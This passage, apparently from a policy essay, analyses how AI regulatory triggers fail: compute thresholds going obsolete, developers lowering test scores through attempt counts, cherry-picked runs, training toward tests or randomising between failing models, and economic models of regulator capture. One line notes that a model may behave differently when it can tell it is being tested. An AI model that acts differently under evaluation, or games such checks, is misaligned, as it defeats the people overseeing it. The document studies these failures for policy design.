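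McCandlish also said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fell outside regulation because of reliance on the compute threshold. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, similarly reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. These cases are weaker evidence about compute than the training figures, because a law can miss an incident for other reasons, such as a narrow definition of what developers must report.

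Anthropic's models look like a case of obsolescence rather than gaming. The company had ordinary commercial reasons to train efficiently, and since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A developer that had designed its models to stay under the higher threshold would be unlikely to ask for a lower one.

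If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, it would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months, when the capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵. Repeated cuts also bring in more weak models that nobody is worried about, because developers differ in efficiency. Of two models trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, one might be close to the frontier and the other well behind it. No threshold of this kind can sort models by what they can do, because it measures only what went into them.

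Legislators have tried to plan for this. The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 also covered models trained with enough computing power that they could be expected to perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That would have kept efficient models under the law, though someone would have had to judge whether their performance was similar. The final version dropped this test and added a condition that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* observes that the cost condition guarded against the opposite error, covering too many models. As computing gets cheaper, the condition exempts more models. If 10²⁶ operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10²⁶ operations before the law applied.

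SB 53 relies on review to update its definitions. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* schedules the Department of Technology's first recommendations for 1 January 2027, with more every year. The department can recommend a new threshold, but the legislature must enact it. If enactment takes another year, a threshold that was right when the department studied it will be about six times too high when it takes effect.

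Some researchers propose a measure closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss, so loss reflects progress that a count of operations doesn't. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer held to a fixed loss could therefore still make the model much more capable by putting more effort into that later stage.

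### Test scores as triggers

A test measures what a model can do, so better algorithms do not make it outdated in the way they do an operation count. Developers already use tests as triggers for their own decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes company frameworks that name intolerable capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic training create biological weapons, and that connect test results to decisions about release. But a test score depends on many choices that do not affect an operation count.

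A developer can lower a model's test score by allowing fewer attempts at each question. If a model answers each question correctly in 30% of attempts, it scores 30% when only the first attempt counts. When any success in five attempts counts, it scores 83%, provided the attempts are independent. A developer that wants a low score under a fixed trigger would choose the single attempt, and could defend the choice as standard practice.

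A developer can also test many times and report the result it likes. Suppose the virology model's true average is 47% and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of 27 runs would average about 43%, which is under the 44% limit, even though the developer had not changed the model.

The number 27 comes from a real case, although there the developer wanted a high score. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and the version it released to the public ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private versions that Meta had tried on the site before the release. No law depended on the ranking, so Meta gained only publicity. The same method would work on a legal trigger if the developer could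 test versions privately and choose which one to submit.

A developer has similar freedom in choosing what to compare its model with. If a law had limited how much a model may help novices, Reflection's choice to compare Beam with a rival model could have determined whether Beam was legal.

Training toward the test is more damaging because rerunning the test won't reveal it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models how this makes a test less informative. It treats a score as the sum of the model's true quality, a systematic bias, and random error divided by the test's validity. A question adds to validity if its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage, and it adds less if developers have seen it or trained for it.

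If a test has 100 questions and each adds 1 to its validity, its validity is 100. If models can easily answer 60 of them a year later, those questions no longer separate a strong model from a weaker one, and validity falls to 40. If developers have also trained on similar questions, so that the remaining ones lose half their value, validity falls to 20 and the random error in the score is five times what it was. Systematic bias is worse for a regulator, because training toward the test can push every score in the same direction, and adding more questions of the same kind would not average that out.

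AI models can quickly approach the maximum score on a test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, and companies have since stopped reporting the results. If a legislature in 2020 had set 80% as the threshold for a dangerous model, every leading model would have crossed it within a few years, and the trigger would no longer have distinguished between them.

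Replacing a worn-out test gets harder over time. Esposito and Zhang argue that useful new questions must be about as hard as the best models can handle, and that few experts can write them. They support this with data on more than a thousand professionals from micro1, a platform that supplies such experts and so has an interest in the conclusion. They advise publishing the procedure for building and scoring a test but keeping the questions secret and renewing them. In the cost model, this raises the cost of gaming, because a developer can no longer run the real test on a half-trained model to see whether it will pass. The law can still set the threshold and the procedure in advance, so the trigger can remain fixed.

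Even a secret test has a limit, since a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

### Requirements that a mixture of bad models can pass

Some requirements can be gamed because of their logical form, however good the test is. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out which ones in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*. They assume the regulator can't inspect the model and sees only how the service performs on a sample of cases. A developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on those results. The regulator wants terms under which a developer expects a profit only if its service meets the requirement, so that other developers stay out.

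Singh and colleagues prove that such terms exist if and only if the failing results form a closed, convex set, which statisticians call a credal set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two failing services also fails. "Closed" means, roughly, that a service on the boundary counts as failing.

For example, a law might limit dangerous help to under 3% of a model's biology tests and under 3% of its hacking tests. Model G gives such help 4% of the time on biology and 1% on hacking. Model H gives it 1% of the time on biology and 4% on hacking, so both models fail. The developer then sells a service that sends each request to G or H at random, and the service gives dangerous help 2.5% of the time on each subject. It passes both tests, although the developer has not improved either model.

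A limit on the average avoids this. G, H and the mixture all average 2.5% across the two subjects, so a law that required an average under 2% would stop all three. No mixture of failing models can pass, because the average of two numbers that are too high is also too high. A requirement to pass every test on a checklist usually doesn't rule this out, because two models can fail different tests and their mixture might pass them all.

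Singh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an example in which a regulator forbids three patterns of results. Each pattern gives two of three possible outcomes a probability of 0.35 and the other a probability of 0.30, and the patterns differ in which outcome gets 0.30. A developer that picks one of the three patterns at random, with equal chances, produces each outcome a third of the time. This matches none of the forbidden patterns, so a regulator that checks them one by one grants the developer a valuable licence. The regulator would refuse the licence if it also forbade every mixture of the patterns.

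A rule that blocks every mixture would also block some honest developers. In the example of biology and hacking, the regulator would have to refuse any service whose two rates add up to 3% or more. An honest developer with a single model at 2% on each subject passes both original tests, but the regulator would refuse it because, from the outside, its results look just like those of a mixture. The regulator could tell the two apart by inspecting the system and testing each model separately, but Singh and colleagues assume it lacks that access.

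Averages have a different weakness, which is that a low rate in one area can offset a high rate in another. A model that gives dangerous help 3.9% of the time on biology and never on hacking averages 1.95%, which is under a 2% limit. A legislature that cares most about biology may set a separate limit for it and accept some randomising as a result. It could also give biology more weight in the average. If biology had three quarters of the weight, this model would score about 2.9% and fail.

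So far, the evidence that developers could benefit from randomising comes from proofs and simulations, not from the conduct of any AI company. The theorem also assumes that the test results fairly represent how the service behaves. A developer that trains its model to refuse the test questions could bring both rates down to 1% without randomising, and the model might still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. The developer would have met the requirement by changing the measurement, as banks have done with capital rules.

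## Laffont and Tirole's model of regulatory capture

A developer can game a fixed trigger alone, but it can capture a regulator only if officials cooperate. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked out what that cooperation is worth to a firm and how a legislature should respond. The firm in their model is a monopoly, such as an electricity company, and the regulator's job is to keep its costs down. They assume that officials act in their own interest, that the firm can offer them favors, and that the legislature knows this when it sets the terms.

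### Who knows what, and who moves when

The model has three tiers: a firm, an agency that supervises it, and a legislature that decides how to pay both. The firm makes something the public needs at a cost of β − e per unit, where β is the unit cost before any effort to save money and e is the effort managers put into reducing it. An efficient firm has a lower β than an inefficient one, and Δβ is the difference. Effort places a burden of ψ(e) on the managers, and each extra bit of effort adds more to that burden than the last.

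The firm knows its own β. The legislature sees only the final cost, so it can't tell whether a low cost comes from hard work or from favorable conditions. The agency investigates, and with probability p it learns β and has proof that it can show to the legislature. It can hide this proof and say that it found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

The firm and the agency learn their information first. The legislature then announces how its payments to each of them will depend on the agency's report and the firm's final cost. Next, the firm and the agency can make a secret deal. Finally, the agency reports, the firm produces, and the legislature pays as promised.

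The legislature wants the largest total gain for consumers, the firm and the agency together. It objects to the firm's profit only because it must fund that profit through taxes that distort the economy. Each dollar it spends costs the public 1 + λ dollars, and Laffont and Tirole put λ at about 0.3 for the United States.

### What the agency's silence is worth

Suppose the firm makes one unit and effort costs e²/2. β is 2 for an inefficient firm and 1.5 for an efficient one, so Δβ is 0.5, and half of all firms are efficient. If the agency proves the firm's type, the legislature demands an effort of 1, the point where a little more effort costs the managers as much as it saves. The legislature pays the firm just enough to cover its costs, so neither type makes extra profit.

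If the agency reports nothing, the legislature has to offer terms that an inefficient firm would accept. It must pay that firm ψ(e) for its effort. But an efficient firm can pretend to be inefficient and reach the same final cost with Δβ less effort. It would collect ψ(e), spend only ψ(e − Δβ), and keep the difference:

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

Φ(e) is the efficient firm's informational rent, the gain it makes from private knowledge of its own efficiency. The legislature has to leave the firm this much, or the firm would pretend to be inefficient. In the example, Φ(e) = 0.5e − 0.125.

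Only an efficient firm would pay the agency to stay silent, because an inefficient firm breaks even whether or not the agency proves its type.

The legislature can reduce the rent by asking for less effort from a firm that claims to be inefficient. If the firm really is inefficient, a small cut in effort wastes 1.3 × (1 − e) per unit cut. If it is efficient, the cut lowers its rent by half a unit per unit cut, which saves 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 in tax costs. Both types are equally likely, so the legislature stops cutting when 1.3 × (1 − e) = 0.15, at an effort of 0.885.

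At that effort, an inefficient firm's final cost is 1.115 and its managers' effort costs them 0.391. An efficient firm reaches the same final cost with an effort of 0.385, which costs its managers 0.074. Its rent is the difference between the two effort costs, 0.317. The efficient firm can earn this rent even without capture, because an honest agency sometimes finds nothing.

### The price of an honest report

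If the agency has proof that the firm is efficient but stays silent, the firm keeps Φ(e), so it would give any bribe worth less than that for the agency's silence. The background paper for Tirole's 2014 Nobel Prize explains that "bribe" in this model is shorthand for any favor, such as a lucrative job. Laffont and Tirole consider cash bribes uncommon and list other inducements: hopes of future employment, personal friendships, campaign contributions to politicians who have power over the agency, and a firm's willingness not to criticize the agency in public.

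Such favors are a wasteful way to pay someone. An official would usually prefer money to dinners, may dislike betraying the public, and risks punishment. A favor worth $1 to the official therefore costs the firm 1 + λf dollars, where λf is the extra cost of passing favors. Since the firm will spend at most Φ(e), the official can gain at most Φ(e)/(1 + λf). The agency will report honestly if the legislature adds a reward at least that large:

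reward for proving that the firm is efficient ≥ Φ(e)/(1 + λf)

The reward also costs tax money and rises with the rent, so the legislature has a second reason to reduce the rent. Suppose the agency learns the truth half the time (p = 0.5) and favors cost nothing to pass (λf = 0). A proven efficient firm, an unproven efficient firm and an unproven inefficient firm are then equally likely. Cutting effort now saves 0.15 on the agency's reward as well as 0.15 on the firm's rent, so the legislature keeps cutting until 1.3 × (1 − e) = 0.30. Effort falls to 0.769 and the rent to 0.260.

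| Extra cost of passing favors (λf) | Effort asked of an unproven inefficient firm | Efficient firm's rent if the agency is silent | Agency's reward for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too high for any favor | 0.885 | 0.317 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.862 | 0.306 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 0.827 | 0.288 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 0.769 | 0.260 | 0.260 |

The firm's ability to offer favors hurts it, because the legislature anticipates them and leaves it a smaller rent. Economists call the new terms low-powered, meaning that the firm bears less of its own costs and so has less reason to cut them. The Nobel Prize paper points out that when an inefficient firm tries less hard than it could, this may result from the best available response to the threat of capture, though an outsider might blame bad regulation.

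### Making less depend on the report

Laffont and Tirole prove that the legislature can do no better than to set terms under which nobody wants to make a secret deal. No official receives a favor under these terms, but the threat of capture still changes policy. An investigator who found no corrupt officials therefore could not conclude that capture had no effect.

The threat of capture makes the legislature reduce the firm's stake, which is how much the firm gains or loses depending on what the agency reports. Letting less depend on those reports reduces discretion in the economists' sense and moves policy toward fixed rules. At the extreme, the legislature could refuse to let any inefficient firm produce. An efficient firm would then gain nothing by pretending to be inefficient, and in this two-type model the legislature would not need a report.

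The legislature could also do without reports when the firm must produce. In the example, an agency that no firm could influence would add 0.026 to expected welfare, before its running costs, compared with a legislature that gets no reports and always offers the same terms. If favors cost nothing to pass, the agency adds only 0.004, about a sixth as much. Proof that a firm is efficient then saves no money, because the legislature pays the agency whatever it would otherwise have left with the firm. The agency is still useful because it can sometimes prove that a firm is inefficient, which lets the legislature safely demand full effort.

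In this example, capture removes most of discretion's advantage over a fixed rule, but doesn't make the fixed rule better. Reducing the stake recovers only about a tenth of the welfare that the threat of capture destroys, and the rest is still lost to the tax cost of the reward.

The legislature also makes one decision more sensitive to the report. It demands an effort of 1 from an inefficient firm if the agency has proved it inefficient and 0.769 if it hasn't, a wider gap than the 1 and 0.885 it would choose without capture. It can do this because an inefficient firm earns no rent in either case, so nobody in this version of the model would pay the agency to hide the proof. The lesson about making decisions less sensitive to the report therefore applies to decisions that someone would pay to change.

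In this model, better-informed agencies need more of this protection. If the agency learned the truth 70% of the time instead of 50%, effort with free favors would fall to 0.615. The legislature would pay the reward more often, so it would save more by shrinking the rent, and it would less often waste the effort of a truly inefficient firm. A government that makes its regulator more expert therefore has more reason to limit what firms can gain from the regulator's silence.

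Armstrong's *Delegation and Discretion* (1995) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming secret deals. If an agent may simply have different goals, limits on discretion restrain an untrustworthy agent but also stop a trustworthy one from adopting some good policies. The likelier it is that the agent is untrustworthy, the less discretion it should have. In Tirole's later work with Eric Maskin, summarized in the Nobel Prize paper, some officials care about doing good, and voters may reasonably leave long-serving experts a lot of discretion when decisions require a lot of expertise. Decisions about advanced AI require such expertise, which supports giving its regulators more discretion, while Armstrong's argument supports giving them less the likelier they are to be untrustworthy.

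### Why the firm's opponents may also want silence

Laffont and Tirole test whether opposing lobbies cancel out by adding environmentalists to their model. These environmentalists live near the plant and suffer its pollution, but they neither buy its product nor pay the taxes that support it. In this version of the model, output varies, and more output means more pollution.

If the agency proves that the firm is inefficient, the legislature demands full effort. This makes each unit cheaper to produce, so the legislature orders more. If the agency stays silent, the firm exerts less effort, produces less and pollutes less. The environmentalists would therefore pay the agency to hide that proof, while the firm would pay it to hide proof that the firm is efficient.

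To reduce the environmentalists' stake, the legislature brings the two output levels closer together. It orders less output when it has proof that the firm is inefficient and more when the agency is silent. But a saving in unit cost is worth more when the firm makes more units, so the legislature also asks for more effort under silence. More effort means a larger Φ(e), so better-organized environmentalists increase the rent of the firm they oppose. Similarly, a firm with more power to offer favors benefits the environmentalists, because it causes the legislature to lower output under silence, which reduces pollution.

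The result depends on the public needing the product. If the legislature can close an inefficient firm, environmentalists may pressure it into doing so, and the firm would lose its rent. The result also depends on what the environmentalists want. If they campaign for equipment that cleans up pollution, a well-informed legislature would buy more of it, so the environmentalists have no reason to pay for silence.

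An AI regulator could face this kind of pressure from two sides. The developer of a dangerous model would want officials to ignore evidence of the danger, and people who want few models on the market would want officials to ignore evidence that a model is safe. These pressures would not balance, because officials would have reasons to hide both kinds of evidence, and the law would have to guard against each.

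### The rent, the report and the favor for an AI developer

In AI, β corresponds most closely to the cost of making a model safe. Suppose one developer can remove virology from its training data cheaply, while another would have to retrain its model at great expense. A regulator that can't tell them apart may require both to do only what the second can afford. The rent is what the first developer saves by passing for the second. The report is the regulator's evidence of what safety would cost the first developer.

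Laffont and Tirole's model is simpler to apply to version B of the running example, in which a regulator decides whether the risk is reasonable. The rent is the profit from a release that the regulator would have blocked if it had revealed what it knew. The report is the regulator's evidence that the AI model is dangerous. The favor could be a job, early access to new models, or public praise for the agency. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends disclosure of private meetings and waiting periods before officials can join AI laboratories. Both would make favors harder to give.

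Rewarding officials for honest reports would not work well here. If a release is worth $500 million to the developer and a favor worth $1 to an official costs the developer $2, the legislature would have to promise the official $250 million to guarantee an honest report. Even if that favor cost the developer $100, the reward would be $5 million. Many officials would refuse far larger favors and others might accept much smaller ones, but no government is likely to pay bonuses on this scale. The remaining options are to make favors more costly and to reduce the developer's stake in the report.

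Reducing the stake is also riskier in safety regulation than in cost regulation. In Laffont and Tirole's model, weaker incentives only waste some money. But suppose a finding that an AI model is dangerous led to a delay costing the developer $150 million instead of a ban costing $500 million. The developer would have less reason to influence the regulator, but the dangerous model would eventually be released. A safer way to reduce the stake is to require the same costly precautions from every developer above a fixed trigger, whatever the regulator finds. If those precautions cost $100 million, the release is worth only $400 million, so the developer would lose less from an honest report.

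Hiriart and Martimort (2012), in *How much discretion for risk regulators?*, model a firm that can make an accident less likely by taking precautions that nobody can verify. The agency knows more than the legislature about the possible harm but is too friendly to industry. They conclude that the agency should have full discretion if the firm is solvent and only partial discretion otherwise. A likely reason is that a firm that can pay for all the harm it causes already has good reason to be careful, so a friendly agency has less room to favor it. The worst harms people fear from AI could exceed any developer's assets, which on this argument supports partial discretion.

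### If the evidence proves nothing, or the legislature is also biased

Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency's evidence is proof. Some evidence about AI comes close, such as a test result that others can reproduce. But in version B the official must judge whether a risk is reasonable, so one who wants to approve a model can say that the evidence didn't persuade him, without hiding any of it. It is unclear how much this matters for the theory. Chiou's *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* starts from Baliga's 1999 result that the legislature does equally well with provable and unprovable information. Chiou examines whether this holds under different kinds of monitoring and when the supervisor cares about his future career. He finds that career concerns can make collusion worse, and that it may then help to keep part of the supervisor's record from future employers.

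The model also assumes a legislature that serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification, since firms influence legislators too. Legal limits on a benevolent legislature's powers can only do harm, so the model can't explain why constitutions and statutes contain them. Laffont and Tirole (1989) therefore drop the assumption in a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making*. There they ask why American agencies that regulate electricity and telephone companies may set prices but may not pay the companies directly.

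An honest agency would do better with both powers, but an agency that sides with the industry can misuse them. The founders of a constitution cannot foresee every case, so they have to leave some decisions to such an agency, and they may prefer to withhold one of the powers. Consumers and journalists provide a second check, because they can go to court if they find proof that the agency allowed too high a price. Which set of powers is better depends on how wasteful secret deals between the agency and the industry are, and on how well consumers and journalists monitor the agency. The companion paper therefore offers a more direct argument for fixed limits, though Laffont and Tirole admit that they lack a satisfactory theory of laws that leave cases open.

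### Why a firm would keep its promise

An official who hides evidence in return for a job next year has no enforceable contract, so the firm could break its promise once it has its approval. Laffont and Tirole assume that the firm keeps its promise, and they use λf to represent everything that makes secret deals difficult. Martimort's *The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (1999) provides a basis for λf by modeling a firm and an agency that deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

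De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, explain why jobs work better than cash as a reward for lenient officials. Their model resembles version B. In each period a new official checks whether a product is safe, and the government allows its sale unless the official reports a danger. Officials can see how the firm treated their predecessors, so if the firm gives a lenient official a well-paid job, the next one learns that leniency is rewarded. The next official wouldn't see a secret payment, so the firm would gain nothing by honoring a promise to make one. The firm and the official don't need to discuss the arrangement, so investigators have little to find.

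In their numerical example, a sale is worth 20 to the firm, and an unsafe product does harm worth 30. Half of all products are unsafe. An official who finds a danger can hide it in one case out of five, at a personal cost of 0.5. If the firm and official met only once, there would be no capture, because the firm would have no reason to pay afterwards. If instead the firm values next period's profit at 90% of this period's, it can credibly offer up to 2.81 in extra salary, and the government would need a bonus of 2.31 to match it.

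The government could pay that bonus, tolerate some capture, or stop officials from joining the industry. De Chiara and Schwarz also propose a conditional ban, under which officials may take industry jobs only if they reported a danger. Suppose a former official's experience is worth 1 to the industry and each unit of bonus costs society one more unit in taxes. The losses compared with perfect regulation are then:

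| Policy | Loss per period |
|---|---|
| Conditional ban | 0.50 |
| Ban for all officials | 1.00 |
| Tolerating capture | 1.05 |
| Bonus for reporting a danger | 1.16 |

The ranking depends on the cost of public money. If that cost were 0.3, as in the earlier example, the bonus would be the best policy, with a loss of 0.35.

A conditional ban is a fixed trigger that applies to officials. It needs a clear line between favorable and unfavorable reports, which is easier to draw when an official refuses approval than when the official attaches conditions to a release. It may also tempt a firm to neglect safety, because the firm can hire the official only after an unfavorable report. American procurement officials already face a temporary version, which bars them from taking pay from a contractor after an award above a set value.

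De Chiara and Schwarz find that their kind of capture disappears if the government forbids sales unless it has enough reason to allow them, because silence then gains the firm nothing. In their example, that default becomes worthwhile once the harm from an unsafe product exceeds 200, or ten times the firm's profit. The harm from a model that might help someone cause a catastrophe could easily be larger. Under that default, a developer would need officials to find its model safe, and they could still be too lenient in deciding that.

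The hope of an industry job can also improve regulation. Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, argues that officials who want such jobs may build expertise that helps them regulate, and may regulate more aggressively to show firms how capable they are. He also finds that tolerating some secret deals between officials and firms can help, because an official may investigate harder in the hope of finding something worth hiding, and the deal may then fall through. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports empirical work that supports varying restrictions by agency and by type of private job.

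Some evidence suggests that officials protect their chances of a later job. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes a study of the employment records of 22 million American federal employees. Restrictions on later employment begin when an official's salary passes a threshold, and the researchers found unusually many officials just below it. Regulators in this group took fewer enforcement actions and reduced the compliance costs of many rules. This fits the theory that they were trying to stay on good terms with firms, though officials who avoid the restriction might have been lenient anyway. The threshold is a fixed trigger that Congress adopted to limit capture, and the officials appear to have gamed it.

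## Capture through the firm's greater expertise

A firm can get lenient decisions without offering officials anything if the officials depend on it for information. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm has to reward officials for hiding what they know. In two later models, it doesn't have to reward them. In one, the regulator saves money by passing on the firm's information. In the other, officials accept an argument they can't follow because they would rather not admit that they don't understand it.

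### Soft capture: the free report

Agrell and Gautier (2010), in *A theory of soft capture*, start from a similar set-up, in which a low-cost firm earns an informational rent by passing for a high-cost one. The regulator can report on the firm's costs to the legislature by investigating at its own expense or by passing on a free report from the firm, which is less often right. Neither report contains proof, so nobody can punish an inaccurate one.

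The legislature can see that the regulator delivered a report, but not who produced it or how accurate it is, so it can pay only for delivery. If the payment just covers the cost of an investigation, the regulator can keep the money by forwarding the firm's report instead of investigating. The firm also gains, because a less accurate report leaves it more rent. The two sides need no agreement, and a bribe would only create evidence. Agrell and Gautier call this soft capture.

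In an invented example, unit costs are 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the value to the public of another unit starts at 10 and falls by 1 with each unit bought. The legislature buys less from any firm that claims high costs, to discourage low-cost firms from pretending to have them. It cuts those purchases most when the report points to low costs.

| Report | Units bought from a firm claiming high costs, after a report of low / high costs | Low-cost firm's average rent | Public's gain before paying the regulator |
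|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| Firm's, right 70% of the time | 5.67 / 7.57 | 6.24 | 0.19 |
| Regulator's, right 80% of the time | 4.00 / 7.75 | 4.75 | 0.56 |

The low-cost firm earns a higher rent when the legislature knows the firm's report is weak, because the legislature then acts on it less firmly. If the legislature mistook the report for the regulator's, that rent would be only 5.13.

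### Why a legislature puts up with it

Suppose an investigation costs 0.10. Without a regulator, the legislature gains nothing. If it tolerates soft capture, it gains 0.19 at a cost of 0.10, for a net gain of 0.09. It still has to pay the regulator, because the firm volunteers a report only to head off a better one from the regulator, and would supply nothing if the regulator could not afford to investigate.

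The remaining option is to pay the regulator only for reports that turn out to be right. The legislature can do this because it eventually learns the firm's costs from the firm's choice of contract. Investigating raises the regulator's chance of being right from 70% to 80%, so the bonus must be 1 to make investigating worth 0.10 to the regulator. The legislature would pay that bonus 80% of the time, at an average cost of 0.80, for information worth 0.56, so tolerating capture is better. If the firm could offer favors, the bonus would have to be larger still, because the firm would now have a reason to offer them.

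The result reverses if the firm's report is right only 60% of the time. The report is then worth 0.04, which doesn't cover the regulator's pay. The bonus for accuracy falls to 0.50, because investigating now adds 20 percentage points, and the legislature gains 0.16 by paying it. A firm that foresees this will supply a report just good enough for the legislature to tolerate, which in this example means one that is right about 66% of the time. If the regulator's own investigation were right 85% of the time at the same cost, the firm's report would have to be right about 74% of the time. Agrell and Gautier conclude that a regulator needs expertise even if it ends up relying on the firm's work.

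Paying for accuracy would be harder in AI regulation. The legislature in the model soon learns the firm's true costs, but a government may never learn whether an AI model that nobody misused was dangerous, so it would have little to base a bonus on.

Agrell and Gautier support the model with cases. The American workplace safety agency, OSHA, relied on industry consultants who estimated that a rule on vinyl chloride would cost $1 billion. Firms spent between $228 million and $278 million. The agency had few means of checking such figures. Between 1971 and 2004, the workforce it covered doubled to 115 million while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. In Sweden, the government asked the electricity regulator for rules on service quality, and in 2001 the regulator endorsed a voluntary scheme written by the industry's association. When parliament pressed for independent rules, the regulator's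 2005 proposal drew on the structure and payment amounts of the industry scheme.

Both cases fit the model, but they also fit other explanations. Firms often find cheaper ways to comply once they have to, and the Swedish industry's scheme may have been sensible.

### Arguments drawn from an urn

A regulator that reads the firm's evidence carefully can still make the wrong decision if the evidence is too hard for it to understand. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) models this with a bank that wants to avoid tighter regulation. Half of all banks are good. A good bank succeeds with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Society loses 4.4 under tight regulation, whether the bank succeeds or fails, and 10 if a loosely regulated bank fails.

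With no further information, the regulator expects half of banks to fail. Loose regulation would then lead to an average loss of 5, so the regulator regulates strictly. It will choose loose regulation only if the chance of failure is at most 44%, which means it must believe the bank is good with a probability of at least 0.6 (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44).

The bank tries to raise that belief with an argument. Hakenes and Schnabel picture the bank's possible arguments as balls in an urn, with green balls for arguments against regulation and red balls for arguments in favor. In a good bank's urn, 80% of the balls are green, compared with 20% in a bad bank's. The bank pays to draw a ball, looks at it, and can put it back and draw again, but the regulator considers only one ball.

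If the bank had to show its first ball, a green one would raise the regulator's belief from 0.5 to 0.8. But the bank picks which ball to show, and even a bad bank will eventually find a green one if it keeps drawing. The green ball is informative only because a bad bank needs four times as many draws on average, and some bad banks decide the search isn't worth it.

Each ball also has a complexity between 0 and 1. A bank with a sophistication of 0.7 can read only the balls up to 0.7. The regulator accepts only arguments above some minimum complexity, k. More complex arguments are no sounder in this model. The minimum matters because it makes acceptable arguments rarer, and so makes the search more expensive. Avoiding regulation is worth 20 to the bank, and the cost of a draw varies from bank to bank around an average of 1. The share of banks that search until they find an acceptable argument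 is

1 − e^(−20p(0.7 − k))

where p is the bank's probability of success.

With no minimum, nearly all good banks and 94% of bad ones produce an argument, so seeing one raises the regulator's belief that the bank is good to only about 0.52. With a minimum of k = 0.432, 98.6% of good banks and 65.8% of bad ones produce one, so the belief rises to 0.986/(0.986 + 0.658), or 0.6, which is just enough.

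This regulator understands everything, so a more sophisticated bank does no damage. If the bank's sophistication rises to 0.8, the minimum rises to 0.532 and the same share of bad banks gets through.

### Why a cleverer bank gets worse decisions

Now suppose half of all regulators can follow arguments only up to a complexity of 0.5. If they admitted this, they would accept arguments with a complexity between 0.232 and 0.5. That range is as wide as the able regulator's, so the search would cost banks just as much. In this model, limited understanding therefore does not make decisions worse as long as the regulator is open about it.

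But regulators care about their reputations, because their pay in the next job depends on how able they seem. An able regulator either accepts a complex argument or shows what is wrong with it, so a regulator who does neither reveals that he is less able. To avoid this, the less able regulator accepts every argument above 0.5 that an able colleague might accept.

A bank can exploit this by showing a red ball with a complexity between 0.5 and 0.7. An able regulator will spot it, but a less able one can't see the color. Bad banks draw many such balls, since four fifths of theirs are red. Because many bad banks now gamble on a red ball instead of searching for a green one, a green ball becomes slightly better evidence that a bank is good. Able regulators therefore lower the minimum complexity from 0.432 to 0.327, and less able ones copy them.

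Solving Hakenes and Schnabel's equations for banks of different sophistication, with the less able regulator's kept at 0.5, gives these results:

| Bank's sophistication | Minimum complexity | Bad banks that an able regulator spares | Bad banks that a less able regulator spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.232 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 0.272 | 66% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 0.327 | 66% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 0.396 | 66% | 98% |

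At a sophistication of 0.7, about 51% of the banks that the less able regulator spares are good, which is only slightly better than if he had spared every bank without reading anything.

Whether the banks he spares later fail reveals little about his ability. They fail 49% of the time, compared with 44% of those an able regulator spares. Observers put the chance that he is able at 43% if a spared bank fails and 48% if it survives. They would have put it at zero if he had hesitated over the argument.

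Capture can happen even under a strict default, such as the one in the previous section that bars firms from selling unless officials approve. In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, the regulator regulates any bank that fails to persuade it, and capture still occurs.

The example also favors a fixed rule. Regulating every bank costs society 4.4 per bank. An able regulator who listens to arguments also costs society 4.4, because he accepts arguments that only just persuade him, and a less able one costs it 4.9. Listening gains nothing, even before counting what banks spend on the search. Hakenes and Schnabel note that the regulator might do best to commit to ignoring arguments, but that he can't ignore a persuasive one once he has heard it. The result depends on their simplifying assumptions, especially that the regulator reads only one argument and can't investigate for himself.

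Their evidence is the history of bank capital rules, not a statistical test. The rules moved from rigid ratios to requirements based on banks' own risk models, and some banks then reduced their capital to as little as 2% of their assets, unadjusted for risk. The economist Martin Hellwig, from whom they take the term "capture by sophistication", explained this history differently. He thought regulators were so impressed by the new techniques that they lost sight of the conflict between bank managers' interests and the public's. In his account, the regulators were sincere and had nothing to hide.

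### Three remedies and their price

Hakenes and Schnabel first suggest simpler rules. An official can check a bank's capital against its total assets without understanding its risk model, but such a ratio treats safe and risky assets alike. In the example, a good bank left unregulated causes society an average loss of 2 (a 20% chance of losing 10), so regulating it at a cost of 4.4 wastes 2.4.

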